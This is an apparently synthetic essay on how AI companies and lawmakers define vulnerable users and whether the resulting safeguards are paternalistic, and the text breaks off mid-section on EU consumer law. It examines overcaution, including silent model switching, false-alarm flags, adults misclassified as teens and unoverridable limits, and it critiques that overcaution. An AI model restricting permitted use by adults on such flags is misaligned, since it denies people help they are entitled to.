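# Who defines vulnerable users in AI safety policy, and whether that is paternalistic

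## What makes a user vulnerable, and what makes protection paternalistic

An AI assistant is a conversational system open to the public, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most people use assistants for practical tasks, though some companies, such as the maker of Replika, sell theirs mainly as companions. Companies that run assistants build in safeguards. A safeguard is anything that changes what the assistant says or does to prevent harm to its user, such as a refusal, a warning, a switch to a different model, or an alert to another person. Many safeguards apply to everyone, but some apply only, or more strictly, to vulnerable users, people who a company or legislature considers more likely than others to come to harm or less able to protect themselves.

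Definitions of a vulnerable user often cover disabled people, who have often had little say in writing them, and critics call some of the resulting safeguards paternalistic. Philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists used the terms "vulnerable" and "paternalistic" long before anyone applied them to chatbots, and people who argue about safeguards often use them in different senses without noticing.

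A 2023 case shows how a definition of vulnerable users can leave some of them out. That February, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop collecting Italian users' data through its chatbot Replika because it held that minors were receiving inappropriate messages. Luka apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone, including adults who had paid for it. DiPaola and Calo recount in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that some of those adults had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots and were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. Luka later restored the feature for users who had come to rely on it. The regulator had identified children as the vulnerable group, and neither it nor the company had counted the attached adults as vulnerable.

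### Three accounts of vulnerability

Rule-writers most often assign vulnerability by group, such as people of a certain age or with a certain diagnosis. Medical research has the longest record of this, since ethics committees have spent decades deciding who needs extra protection from researchers. Tapscott and Moxon (2025), in *Vulnerability in procedural ethics*, read the national research ethics guidelines of 44 countries. They found a definition of vulnerability in 19 of them and examples of vulnerable groups in 36, so at least 17 countries give examples without defining the term. Children appeared in 80% of the guidelines, mentally disabled people in 59% and physically disabled people in 55%.

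*Vulnerability in Research* quotes a US presidential commission, which held that categories work best when all members of a group are vulnerable for the same reason. The commission's example was children, who differ in maturity but all lack an adult's developed capacity to decide. Categories work much less well for most diagnoses. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence on people with schizophrenia, who on average do worse than comparison groups on tests of the capacity to decide about joining a study. But many score as well as people without the diagnosis, and teaching raises some of the lower scores to the same level. If a committee excludes all psychiatric inpatients, those who would do well never get to take the test.

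Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, proposed in 2009 that people think of vulnerability as layers instead of labels. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read. Being a woman does not make her vulnerable by itself. If the country lifts the restrictions, she loses that layer of vulnerability but keeps the others.

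Palk and colleagues turn Luna's idea into a procedure. An assessor lists the layers of vulnerability in a situation and ranks them by how bad the possible harm is and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on triggers, the conditions that turn a latent vulnerability into actual harm. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, can expose a person to stigma in one town but not in another. The assessor also looks for cascades, where one layer produces more. For example, a student with an undiagnosed disorder cannot concentrate, fails her courses and leaves university, after which her symptoms get worse and she loses touch with her friends. Palk and colleagues warn that overprotection can itself add a layer when it shuts people out of something that would have helped them.

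Philosophers also call this kind of vulnerability situational. A digital product's design is part of the user's situation, so a company could create the vulnerability it profits from. DiPaola and Calo imagine a company that engineers flirtation between a chatbot and its users, then offers to sell them erotic chat late at night, when they are most susceptible.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), the best-known code for medical research on human beings, has moved from defining vulnerability by group towards treating it as layered. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025) traced this change in *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*. In 2000 the Association gave five examples of vulnerable groups. By 2013 it had dropped the examples, and since October 2024 it has written of people "in a situation of more vulnerability", for reasons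 that may be fixed or change with context. According to Tapscott and Moxon's evidence, most national guidelines still define vulnerability by group.

Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist, thinks it is a mistake to single anyone out as vulnerable. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) she argued that vulnerability is "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". Bodies fall ill and age, and everybody depends on other people and on institutions. *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not* criticizes the legal fiction of the autonomous, independent, fully functioning adult. Calling only a few groups vulnerable still treats everyone else as that kind of adult.

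If everyone is vulnerable, as Fineman argues, the word no longer helps a company decide whom to protect more. Lindholm and colleagues report that critics find universal accounts too broad and vague to support special protection. Fineman partly answers this objection in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), where she accepts that the shared condition takes different forms in different people. Still, her theory is mainly about whether institutions respond well to human need, and she never meant it as a way to sort people.

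Accounts of vulnerability disagree about who is vulnerable, as two hypothetical adults show. One is an autistic woman of thirty-five with a steady job who spends two hours every evening planning the next day with an assistant. The other is a man of the same age with no diagnosis whose wife died last month. He has started drinking and talks to a companion app until three in the morning. A rule based on diagnosis would cover the woman but not the man. DiPaola and Calo make the same point with the example of a traumatised drinker who gets no special protection because he belongs to no protected category. An assessor using Luna's layers would worry about the man first, and about the woman only if there were a trigger, such as her acting on confident wrong answers that nobody checks. Fineman considers everyone vulnerable, including both of these adults and the people who built the app.

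### Disability and neurodivergence

This disagreement rests on a second one, about what disability is. On the medical model, disability is a defect in a person's body or mind, which experts diagnose and then treat or manage. Disabled activists in Britain developed the social model in the 1970s to oppose this view. They separated impairment, a feature of the body or mind, from disability, the disadvantage that society adds. On the social model, a wheelchair user has an impairment, but steps at a library entrance disable her, and a ramp would fix that while her impairment stayed the same.

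The medical and social models of disability lead to different fixes when an assistant fails a user. Suppose an autistic user takes an ironic reply literally and acts on it. A designer who follows the medical model would attribute the mistake to the user's comprehension deficit, and might add a warning or restrict the topic. A designer who follows the social model would attribute it to a badly written reply, and make the assistant word its replies more directly. Some disabled critics of the social model point out that removing barriers does not remove pain and fatigue. The social model also still allows people to be categorized, since a law that gives disabled people a right to ramps has to specify who has that right.

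"Neurodivergent" describes a person whose mind works differently from what others treat as typical, as with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The American activist Kassiane Asasumasu coined the word around 2000. It is not a diagnosis, and many people use it for themselves without having one. Its breadth is useful to a political movement but makes it a poor predictor of any particular harm. For example, a dyslexic lawyer and an autistic teenager who does not speak may share hardly any risks when they use an assistant.

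### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off, or prevent harm to them.

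Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to pin down. He asks whether a wife limits her suicidal husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills so that he cannot take them. In another case, a father who doubts one child's judgement leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. Dworkin sees no clear interference there, since the first child had no legal claim to the money. The consent condition covers acting against someone's stated wishes, but also acting without their knowledge, since a person who does not know that anything is happening has not consented to it.

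Other writers define paternalism more broadly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "libertarian paternalism" to describe their programme of "nudges", which includes defaults and reminders that steer people towards their own goals and leave every option open. Dworkin replies that a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty, and that "benevolence" would describe much of what they propose just as well. *Internal and External Paternalism* broadens the definition in a different way, so that either interfering with someone's decision-making or being indifferent to their values is enough. A pop-up that urges a user to take a break is probably not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, but it might be by that paper's, depending on how strongly it urges the break.

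None of this makes paternalism wrong by definition, but it matters who has to make the argument. Dworkin reports John Stuart Mill's view that the burden of proof falls on those who resist interference when the person is a child, and on those who want to interfere when the person is an adult of sound mind. Calling an adult vulnerable can shift the burden to those who resist interference, without any argument for shifting it.

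Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher most associated with soft paternalism, held that when a choice is not fully voluntary, others may step in to supply information or point out an error in reasoning, but that they must respect the choice once it is voluntary.

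Whether an intervention counts as soft paternalism therefore depends on how voluntary a choice has to be. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope objects that Feinberg stretched the soft category until it justified interference that is really hard paternalism. Anyone designing a safeguard faces the same temptation, because a high enough standard of voluntariness makes almost any restriction look soft.

### A one-hour limit on chatting

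Suppose a company makes its assistant stop replying after an hour of conversation and start again the next morning. It could impose the limit on all users, let users switch it on themselves, or apply it only to users whom an automatic detector flags as vulnerable. Dworkin's conditions give different results for these three options, even though the time limit is the same.

A limit on all users interferes with anyone who wants to carry on, but it interferes less with users of a free service, who have no claim to a second hour and can open a rival product. Someone who has paid for a month of access has a stronger complaint, and a clause buried in the terms of service is weak evidence that they consented. Whether the limit is paternalistic depends mostly on the company's reason for it. If the company is saving on computing costs, the limit is not paternalistic, however annoying it is. If the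 company wants to protect people who would otherwise talk all night, the limit is paternalistic towards the users who object to it, many of whom were never at risk.

Users who switch the limit on for themselves have consented, so the second condition isn't met and there is no paternalism. But a user may badly want to continue when the hour is up, and if the setting locks until morning, the company is enforcing the user's earlier choice against their current wish. Most people would accept the earlier consent as sufficient, provided the lock was explained at the start and the user can remove it for the following day. A limit that is on by default but that anyone can turn off at once is a nudge, and on Dworkin's definition it hardly interferes with the user.

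The flagged limit meets all three conditions most clearly. It stops a particular adult from doing what other adults may do, for that adult's own good, and the user may not know that the flag exists. Unlike the other two versions, it also requires someone to decide what the detector should look for. If the staff define vulnerability by group, the detector looks for a diagnosis, so it cuts off the autistic woman while she is planning her day and lets the widower keep talking. If they define it by layers, the detector looks for signs of bereavement, drinking and sleeplessness. It then catches the widower, but only by reading his conversations closely. Someone persuaded by Fineman would question flagging users at all and ask why the company had built something that people find so hard to stop using.

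The company could soften the limit by following Feinberg's procedure. After an hour, the assistant would explain to the flagged user why the company is concerned, ask whether they want to go on, and accept the answer. Stopping the conversation regardless of the answer is hard paternalism unless the company can show that this user's choice was not voluntary, which a diagnosis does not do. Palk and colleagues' evidence on schizophrenia counts against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis, even where average scores are lower. The widower, drunk at three in the morning, is a better candidate for a soft intervention than the woman, although no list of diagnoses would include him.

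### Whether a limit is justified, and who may set it

Suppose the company has good evidence that long sessions make some distressed users worse. That evidence bears on whether the limit is justified, but not on whether the company had the standing to decide, on its own, who counts as distressed. People confuse these two questions. An engineer asked who made the decision may answer with a chart of harms prevented, and a campaigner who learns that no disabled person took part in the decision may conclude that the limit must be harmful. A man who pours away his neighbour's whisky may lengthen the neighbour's life without having any right to interfere, and a dietitian the neighbour hired may set him a bad diet despite having every right to set one.

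The *Declaration of Helsinki* covers the justification for including or excluding vulnerable people in one paragraph and participants' role in shaping research in another. When people are especially vulnerable, the World Medical Association tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding them against the harms of including them. It also says, as a general principle for all participants, that researchers should enable people and their communities to share their priorities and take part in designing the research.

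A company can easily claim some standing to limit the use of its product because it owns the product, just as a café owner may close at nine. But a limit applied only to flagged users also involves a judgement about a person, as if the owner made one customer leave at nine and let the one at the next table stay. Owning the café does not obviously give anyone the authority to make that judgement.

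Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about city planning in the United States, defined participation as a redistribution of power. Her paper *A ladder of citizen participation* (1969) measures how much say people have on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people increasing degrees of real power.

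Arnstein's ladder of participation applies readily to the flag. A company informs people when it publishes the signals its detector uses, and consults them when it surveys autistic users about those signals. If it appoints a panel of disabled advisers but keeps the final decision, it has reached placation, where people may advise but powerholders still decide. In a partnership, neither the company nor the panel could change the flag without the other's agreement. Under delegated power, an organisation governed by disabled people would hold most of the votes on the flag, and under citizen control it would run the safeguard. Co-design, in which the people affected share in the decisions, starts at partnership. Arnstein conceded that the ladder was a simplification, but she wrote that participation without a shift in power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

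A high rung does not make a safeguard work, since a panel with full control could still choose a useless flag. But standing and justification do affect each other. People who live with a condition know things about it that designers do not, and Palk and colleagues credit disabled people's growing role in research ethics with much of the progress in challenging paternalistic assumptions about competence. Dworkin also takes seriously the possibility that making one's own decisions is part of what makes a life go well, and disability advocates have a related idea, the dignity of risk. If these ideas are right, a limit that a company sets without involving its users deprives them of something valuable even when it prevents the harm.

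## How AI companies decide which users need protection

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of how they decide when a user needs more care than usual. OpenAI's staff define several kinds of worrying conversation, build systems to detect them, and train ChatGPT in how to respond to them. Anthropic gives Claude a long written description of how it should behave and leaves more of the decision to Claude's judgement during the conversation.

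### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI set out its method in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Staff define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. They begin to measure it, using test conversations, data from real conversations and research with users.
3. They review their definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
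4. They train the model further and change the product to reduce harmful replies.
5. They measure again, and repeat the earlier steps where the results fall short.

OpenAI's staff write detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that each cover one kind of sensitive conversation and include the replies ChatGPT should and should not give. OpenAI uses them to train the model and then to score it.

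In October 2025, OpenAI reported work in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. It describes emotional reliance as a pattern in which someone seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are fairly common emergencies with severe symptoms. The clinicians it consulted agreed with its choice of areas.

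| Category | Users showing signs in a given week | Messages showing signs | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in a hard test, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

Some users fall into more than one category, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve. The shares are small, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the 0.15% estimate still held, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

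All three categories depend on what a person writes, so they are closer to situational than to group-based vulnerability. A diagnosis is neither required nor enough to put a user in any of them. The widower with the companion app could easily meet the description of emotional reliance. The autistic woman who plans her days with an assistant probably shouldn't, if the planning helps her keep her job. But someone has to decide what "at the expense of" relationships means for a person content with fewer relationships than most people have. One of OpenAI's sample conversations begins with a user who likes talking to AI more than to people, and the model's reply encourages human company.

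OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations, the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its taxonomies by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with that August's version of GPT-5. Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones, and found that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o.

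These figures show that ChatGPT came to follow OpenAI's taxonomies more closely, but not whether users did better afterwards. The difference may not matter much for suicide, since hardly anyone disputes that an assistant should withhold instructions and offer a helpline. It matters more for emotional reliance, because if a taxonomy treats a harmless habit as concerning, a model that follows it more closely will score higher while treating people with that habit worse.

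### Who checks the definitions

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in the October work. They came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. Others rated the safety of replies from different models, analysed them in more detail, or gave general advice.

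When clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had approved half the replies at random. OpenAI calls this level of agreement fair. The remaining disagreement suggests that even the professions OpenAI chose to consult often have no settled view of what a good reply is, so somebody at OpenAI has to pick one before the model can learn it.

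OpenAI also has a smaller group of advisers, which it introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Its members include:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech who works on mental health
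- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychology professor who designs digital games for mental health
- David Mohr, who studies technological treatments for depression and anxiety at Northwestern University
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation in California

The council advises OpenAI on what healthy interaction with AI looks like. Before OpenAI formed it, several members had helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it remains responsible for its decisions, so the council can't block them.

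In its announcements about the council, the clinicians and age prediction, OpenAI names no disability-led organisation and does not describe consulting neurodivergent users as a group. It does name other organisations, including the American Psychological Association and ConnectSafely, which advises families about online safety. OpenAI may still have consulted disabled people. It lists its council members' professional credentials, and some members may be disabled or neurodivergent. User research is part of the second step, and *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, which presents a test that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, has a section on users' perspectives. But being studied by a company does not give users the power to reject its definition of emotional reliance.

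The public can also have a say through the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that any employee can comment on the document or propose a change, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. People outside the company can send feedback, and OpenAI credits them with many changes. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, this is consultation, and the council is at most one rung higher, at placation, so neither is co-design.

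Clinicians are an obvious choice for defining psychosis because they are trained to recognise it, but the case for having them define emotional reliance is weaker. They mostly meet people who are doing badly, and someone whose long evenings with an assistant help her manage her life has no reason to see one. A panel of heavy users who are doing well would know things about reliance that psychiatrists might never come across.

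### What a flag sets off

When OpenAI's systems detect a sensitive conversation, ChatGPT may answer with a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it planned to send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

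By the end of that month the trigger had broadened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this went much further than acute distress. A person can discuss a divorce or a dead pet without being in danger. Turley added that the system decides separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users objected.

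OpenAI has since changed the models involved several times, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025 it began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had trained to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. In February 2026 it retired GPT-5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it kept the automatic switching. On its help page for the GPT-6 models, OpenAI says that the Instant setting won't move Plus and Pro subscribers to a higher thinking level for a complex request, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety".

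By Dworkin's definition, switching users to another model comes close to paternalism. OpenAI does it for the user's good, and a user who doesn't think to ask may never find out, so it is hard to say they consented. The interference is slight, though, because the user still gets an answer and can keep talking. It is more serious for someone who pays for a subscription in order to choose the model.

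Since May 2026 a flag can also affect later conversations. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a separate chat. A question about medication doses might look harmless by itself but worrying the day after a conversation about suicide. Clinicians helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary, how much to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

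The summaries seem to help ChatGPT respond safely when danger emerges over several conversations. In OpenAI's tests of such cases, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. OpenAI also scored the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. With the summaries, a false alarm can make ChatGPT more cautious the next day instead of affecting only a single reply.

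Some of OpenAI's rules apply to everyone, whether or not a system has flagged them. In October 2025 the company added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user thinks of ChatGPT as a companion. OpenAI placed the section at the "root" level, the highest, so even an adult who has thought carefully about it can't override it. The same adult can instruct ChatGPT to be blunt or to insult them for fun. Nobody has a right to a particular tone from a chatbot, so the rule may not count as interference in Dworkin's sense. But a soft paternalist would want it to stop applying once an informed adult had declined it.

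### Why most flags are false alarms

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if it is accurate. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, where it compares its systems to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI published no error rates with those figures, so the rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

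Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other users. The 0.15% figure matches OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, but the other numbers are made up.

- 1,500 users are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 users are not at risk, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.
- The detector flags 11,335 people in all, and 1,350 of those flags are right.

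Precision, the share of flagged people who really are at risk, is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%. These numbers also show why OpenAI is cautious about its estimates of how common these conversations are. Counting the flags would suggest that 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure.

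Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the flag does. If it adds a helpline number to a reply, about seven people see the number unnecessarily for every one who needs it, and most people would accept that. If it ends the conversation or alerts a relative, the same error rate is much harder to defend.

The false alarms may also fall more heavily on users whose ordinary writing resembles the signs of distress that the detector looks for. They might write very long messages late at night or return to one subject repeatedly. Suppose that 0.5% of this group are at risk, more than three times the share among users in general, and that the detector wrongly flags 3% of those who are not.

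| Per million users | Users in general | The group |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 4,500 |
| Not at risk | 998,500 | 995,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 12% | 13% |

A member of the group who is not at risk is three times as likely to be flagged as someone outside the group who is not at risk. An auditor who compared precision would miss this, because the group's higher rate of real risk makes a flag about as likely to be right there as elsewhere. If the group's false-alarm rate were 1%, as it is for everyone else, its precision would be 31%.

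The difference grows with time. If the detector checked every user weekly and its mistakes fell at random, 41% of people in the general population who were never at risk would have at least one false alarm within a year, compared with 79% of such people in the group. Real mistakes would probably not fall at random, because the same habits would set off the detector week after week. Fewer people would then have false alarms, but those who did would have many.

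None of this is evidence that ChatGPT flags autistic people, or any other neurodivergent group, too often. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare false-alarm rates between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each one. It could test volunteers instead of asking every user whether they have a diagnosis.

### When ChatGPT is unsure of a user's age

OpenAI does not require strong evidence that a ChatGPT user is a minor before treating them as one, although doing so could reduce false alarms. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it announced that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 when it was not confident about their age or had incomplete information, and would give adults ways to prove otherwise. A month later, in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it repeated the policy in softer words, promising "a safer experience" in uncertain cases.

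OpenAI's rules for teenagers are group-based. It justifies them with research on how teenagers differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses, responding to their peers and managing emotions, and it showed the rules to the American Psychological Association beforehand. Age is the category with the best claim to work this way. But OpenAI usually can't see a user's age, so ChatGPT predicts it from how they behave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the help page that OpenAI had in place in November 2026, lists examples of the signals:

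- the general topics a person talks about
- the times of day they use ChatGPT
- how they use the account
- how long the account has existed

The prediction can overrule the date of birth a user gave at signup, and it can change later, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may start being treated as a teenager. According to the help page, an account may move to the teenage group if the system predicts that its owner "may be under 18", though the page doesn't repeat the rule about uncertain cases.

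Since August 2026, OpenAI has put those accounts in a separate version of the product, which it presented in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reduces violent and sexual content, refuses romantic roleplay and reminds users to take breaks. If someone seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, it steers them towards a study mode that asks guiding questions before giving answers. A dyslexic adult on an evening course who wants a plain summary of a chapter might be steered there too, because of what she studies and when. OpenAI gives no error rate on the help page, so readers can't tell from it how often this happens to adults, or to which ones.

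An adult wrongly placed outside the adult version can verify their age by sending a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, to a company called Persona, which deletes it within seven days. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always" have a fast, simple way to do this. By November, OpenAI's help page guaranteed it only for adults moved out of the adult version by a new age prediction. Everyone else was told to check whether verification was available for their account.

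An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager has to prove their age with a photograph of their face, whereas Mill would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI. OpenAI can reply that this inconveniences the adult for a minute, while treating a distressed fourteen-year-old as an adult could lead to a death. That is a strong argument if the teenage version of ChatGPT protects teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested the teenage version and concluded that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

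### Anthropic's appeal to judgement

Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, mostly explains the company's reasons instead of setting fixed rules. It discusses one rule that would fit easily into a policy on vulnerable users: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Askell and colleagues argue against training Claude to follow such a rule even when it doesn't serve the person. They worry that Claude would draw the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

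In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to weigh a user's autonomy and wellbeing together. Autonomy means the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the programmer's way. Attending to wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now. If the programmer mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to bring it up. Anthropic wants Claude to show this care "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It also considers excessive caution as serious a problem as the risk of doing harm.

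The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. By this standard, the reliance of the woman who plans her evenings is acceptable if she has thought about it and is glad of the help. The standard suits her better than a category of emotional reliance because it depends on her own values rather than on how long she uses Claude or how many friends she has.

But "would endorse" is a prediction about her, and Claude has to make it during the conversation. Claude could ask her and accept the answer, which is roughly what Feinberg's soft paternalist would do. It could instead infer the answer from what it knows about people in general, but this goes wrong for people who are unlike most others. Someone who needs little company, for example, may endorse an arrangement that most people would regret. Claude could also hear her say yes and decide that she hadn't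 reflected enough, which would invite Pope's complaint about Feinberg.

Asking users is not always enough either. If the widower, drunk in the small hours, said he was perfectly happy with the arrangement, Claude could reasonably doubt him.

Anthropic's staff decide how Claude learns to make these judgements. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. For future versions, it expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. The announcement doesn't name any disability-led organisation. Anthropic's consultation therefore has much the same gap as OpenAI's, although it relies on philosophers where OpenAI relies on clinicians.

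Askell and colleagues concede that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. This matters to anyone who thinks an assistant has treated them unfairly. OpenAI's approach at least produces categories and rates that outsiders can argue about, such as the 0.15% of users it considers too attached to ChatGPT. If Claude is too protective of autistic users, each judgement might look reasonable on its own, and someone would have to compare many conversations to notice the pattern.

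## How laws define vulnerable users

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their definitions of a vulnerable user whenever they like, but they must also obey laws that contain separate definitions. It is useful to ask whom each law names, how it affects those people, and whom the lawmakers consulted. The charge of paternalism depends mostly on how the law affects the people it names. A legislature may name disabled people to punish companies that take advantage of them, or to make companies restrict what disabled people can do.

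### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans any AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

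Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on how to read it. The guidance does not bind the courts. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
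2. The system exploits a vulnerability that is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products. If the harm was significant, the ban would apply even if the company did not intend this and the chatbot picked up the sales technique in training.

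The four conditions restrict the company that would exploit the disabled person, not the person herself. She can still use chatbots, talk to them all night and spend her money badly. Dworkin calls laws that restrict manufacturers to protect their customers "impure" paternalism, and a ban on making cigarettes would be an example. The AI Act differs from such a ban because smokers choose to smoke, while the Act applies only when a system has distorted someone's choice, so even a soft paternalist could accept it.

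The Act does not define vulnerability, and the Commission reads the word broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility. But the Commission takes "due to" to mean that the susceptibility must come from belonging to one of the listed groups. It explicitly excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. So Article 5(1)(b) would not protect the widower with the companion app unless he was also old, disabled or poor.

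Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, might protect him, but the authorities would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require this, because the Commission assumes that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

This assumption makes it easier to prove a case on behalf of a disabled user, but it generalises about disabled people's competence, and Palk and colleagues' evidence on schizophrenia counts against that kind of generalisation. The Commission is also inconsistent about what disability is. It borrows a definition from EU accessibility law, in which impairments hinder people "in interaction with other barriers", which is close to the social model. But it also writes that disabled people "can be more easily influenced or exploited due to their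 impairment", which is the medical model. It adds that an inaccessible app does not exploit anyone, because it doesn't target their vulnerabilities.

A company could try to avoid the ban by excluding disabled people from its product. The Commission discourages this by listing systems that fall outside the ban, such as assistants for older people, adapted learning tools and software that removes barriers for disabled users. But it also recommends a "precautionary approach" towards vulnerable groups where the harm is uncertain. A cautious company might therefore make its assistant refuse to discuss money with anyone who mentions a learning disability. The AI Act doesn't require that, and the Commission's suggestions for complying are mostly about the product, such as being open about how it works and giving users control over it.

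### The vulnerable consumer

EU consumer law has protected vulnerable customers for longer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead or pressure people into purchases they would not otherwise make. Courts normally judge a trader's conduct by its likely effect on the average consumer, whom they assume to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

Article 5(3) of the directive changes this standard for some groups. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it "because of their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The court then asks how the average member of that group would react.

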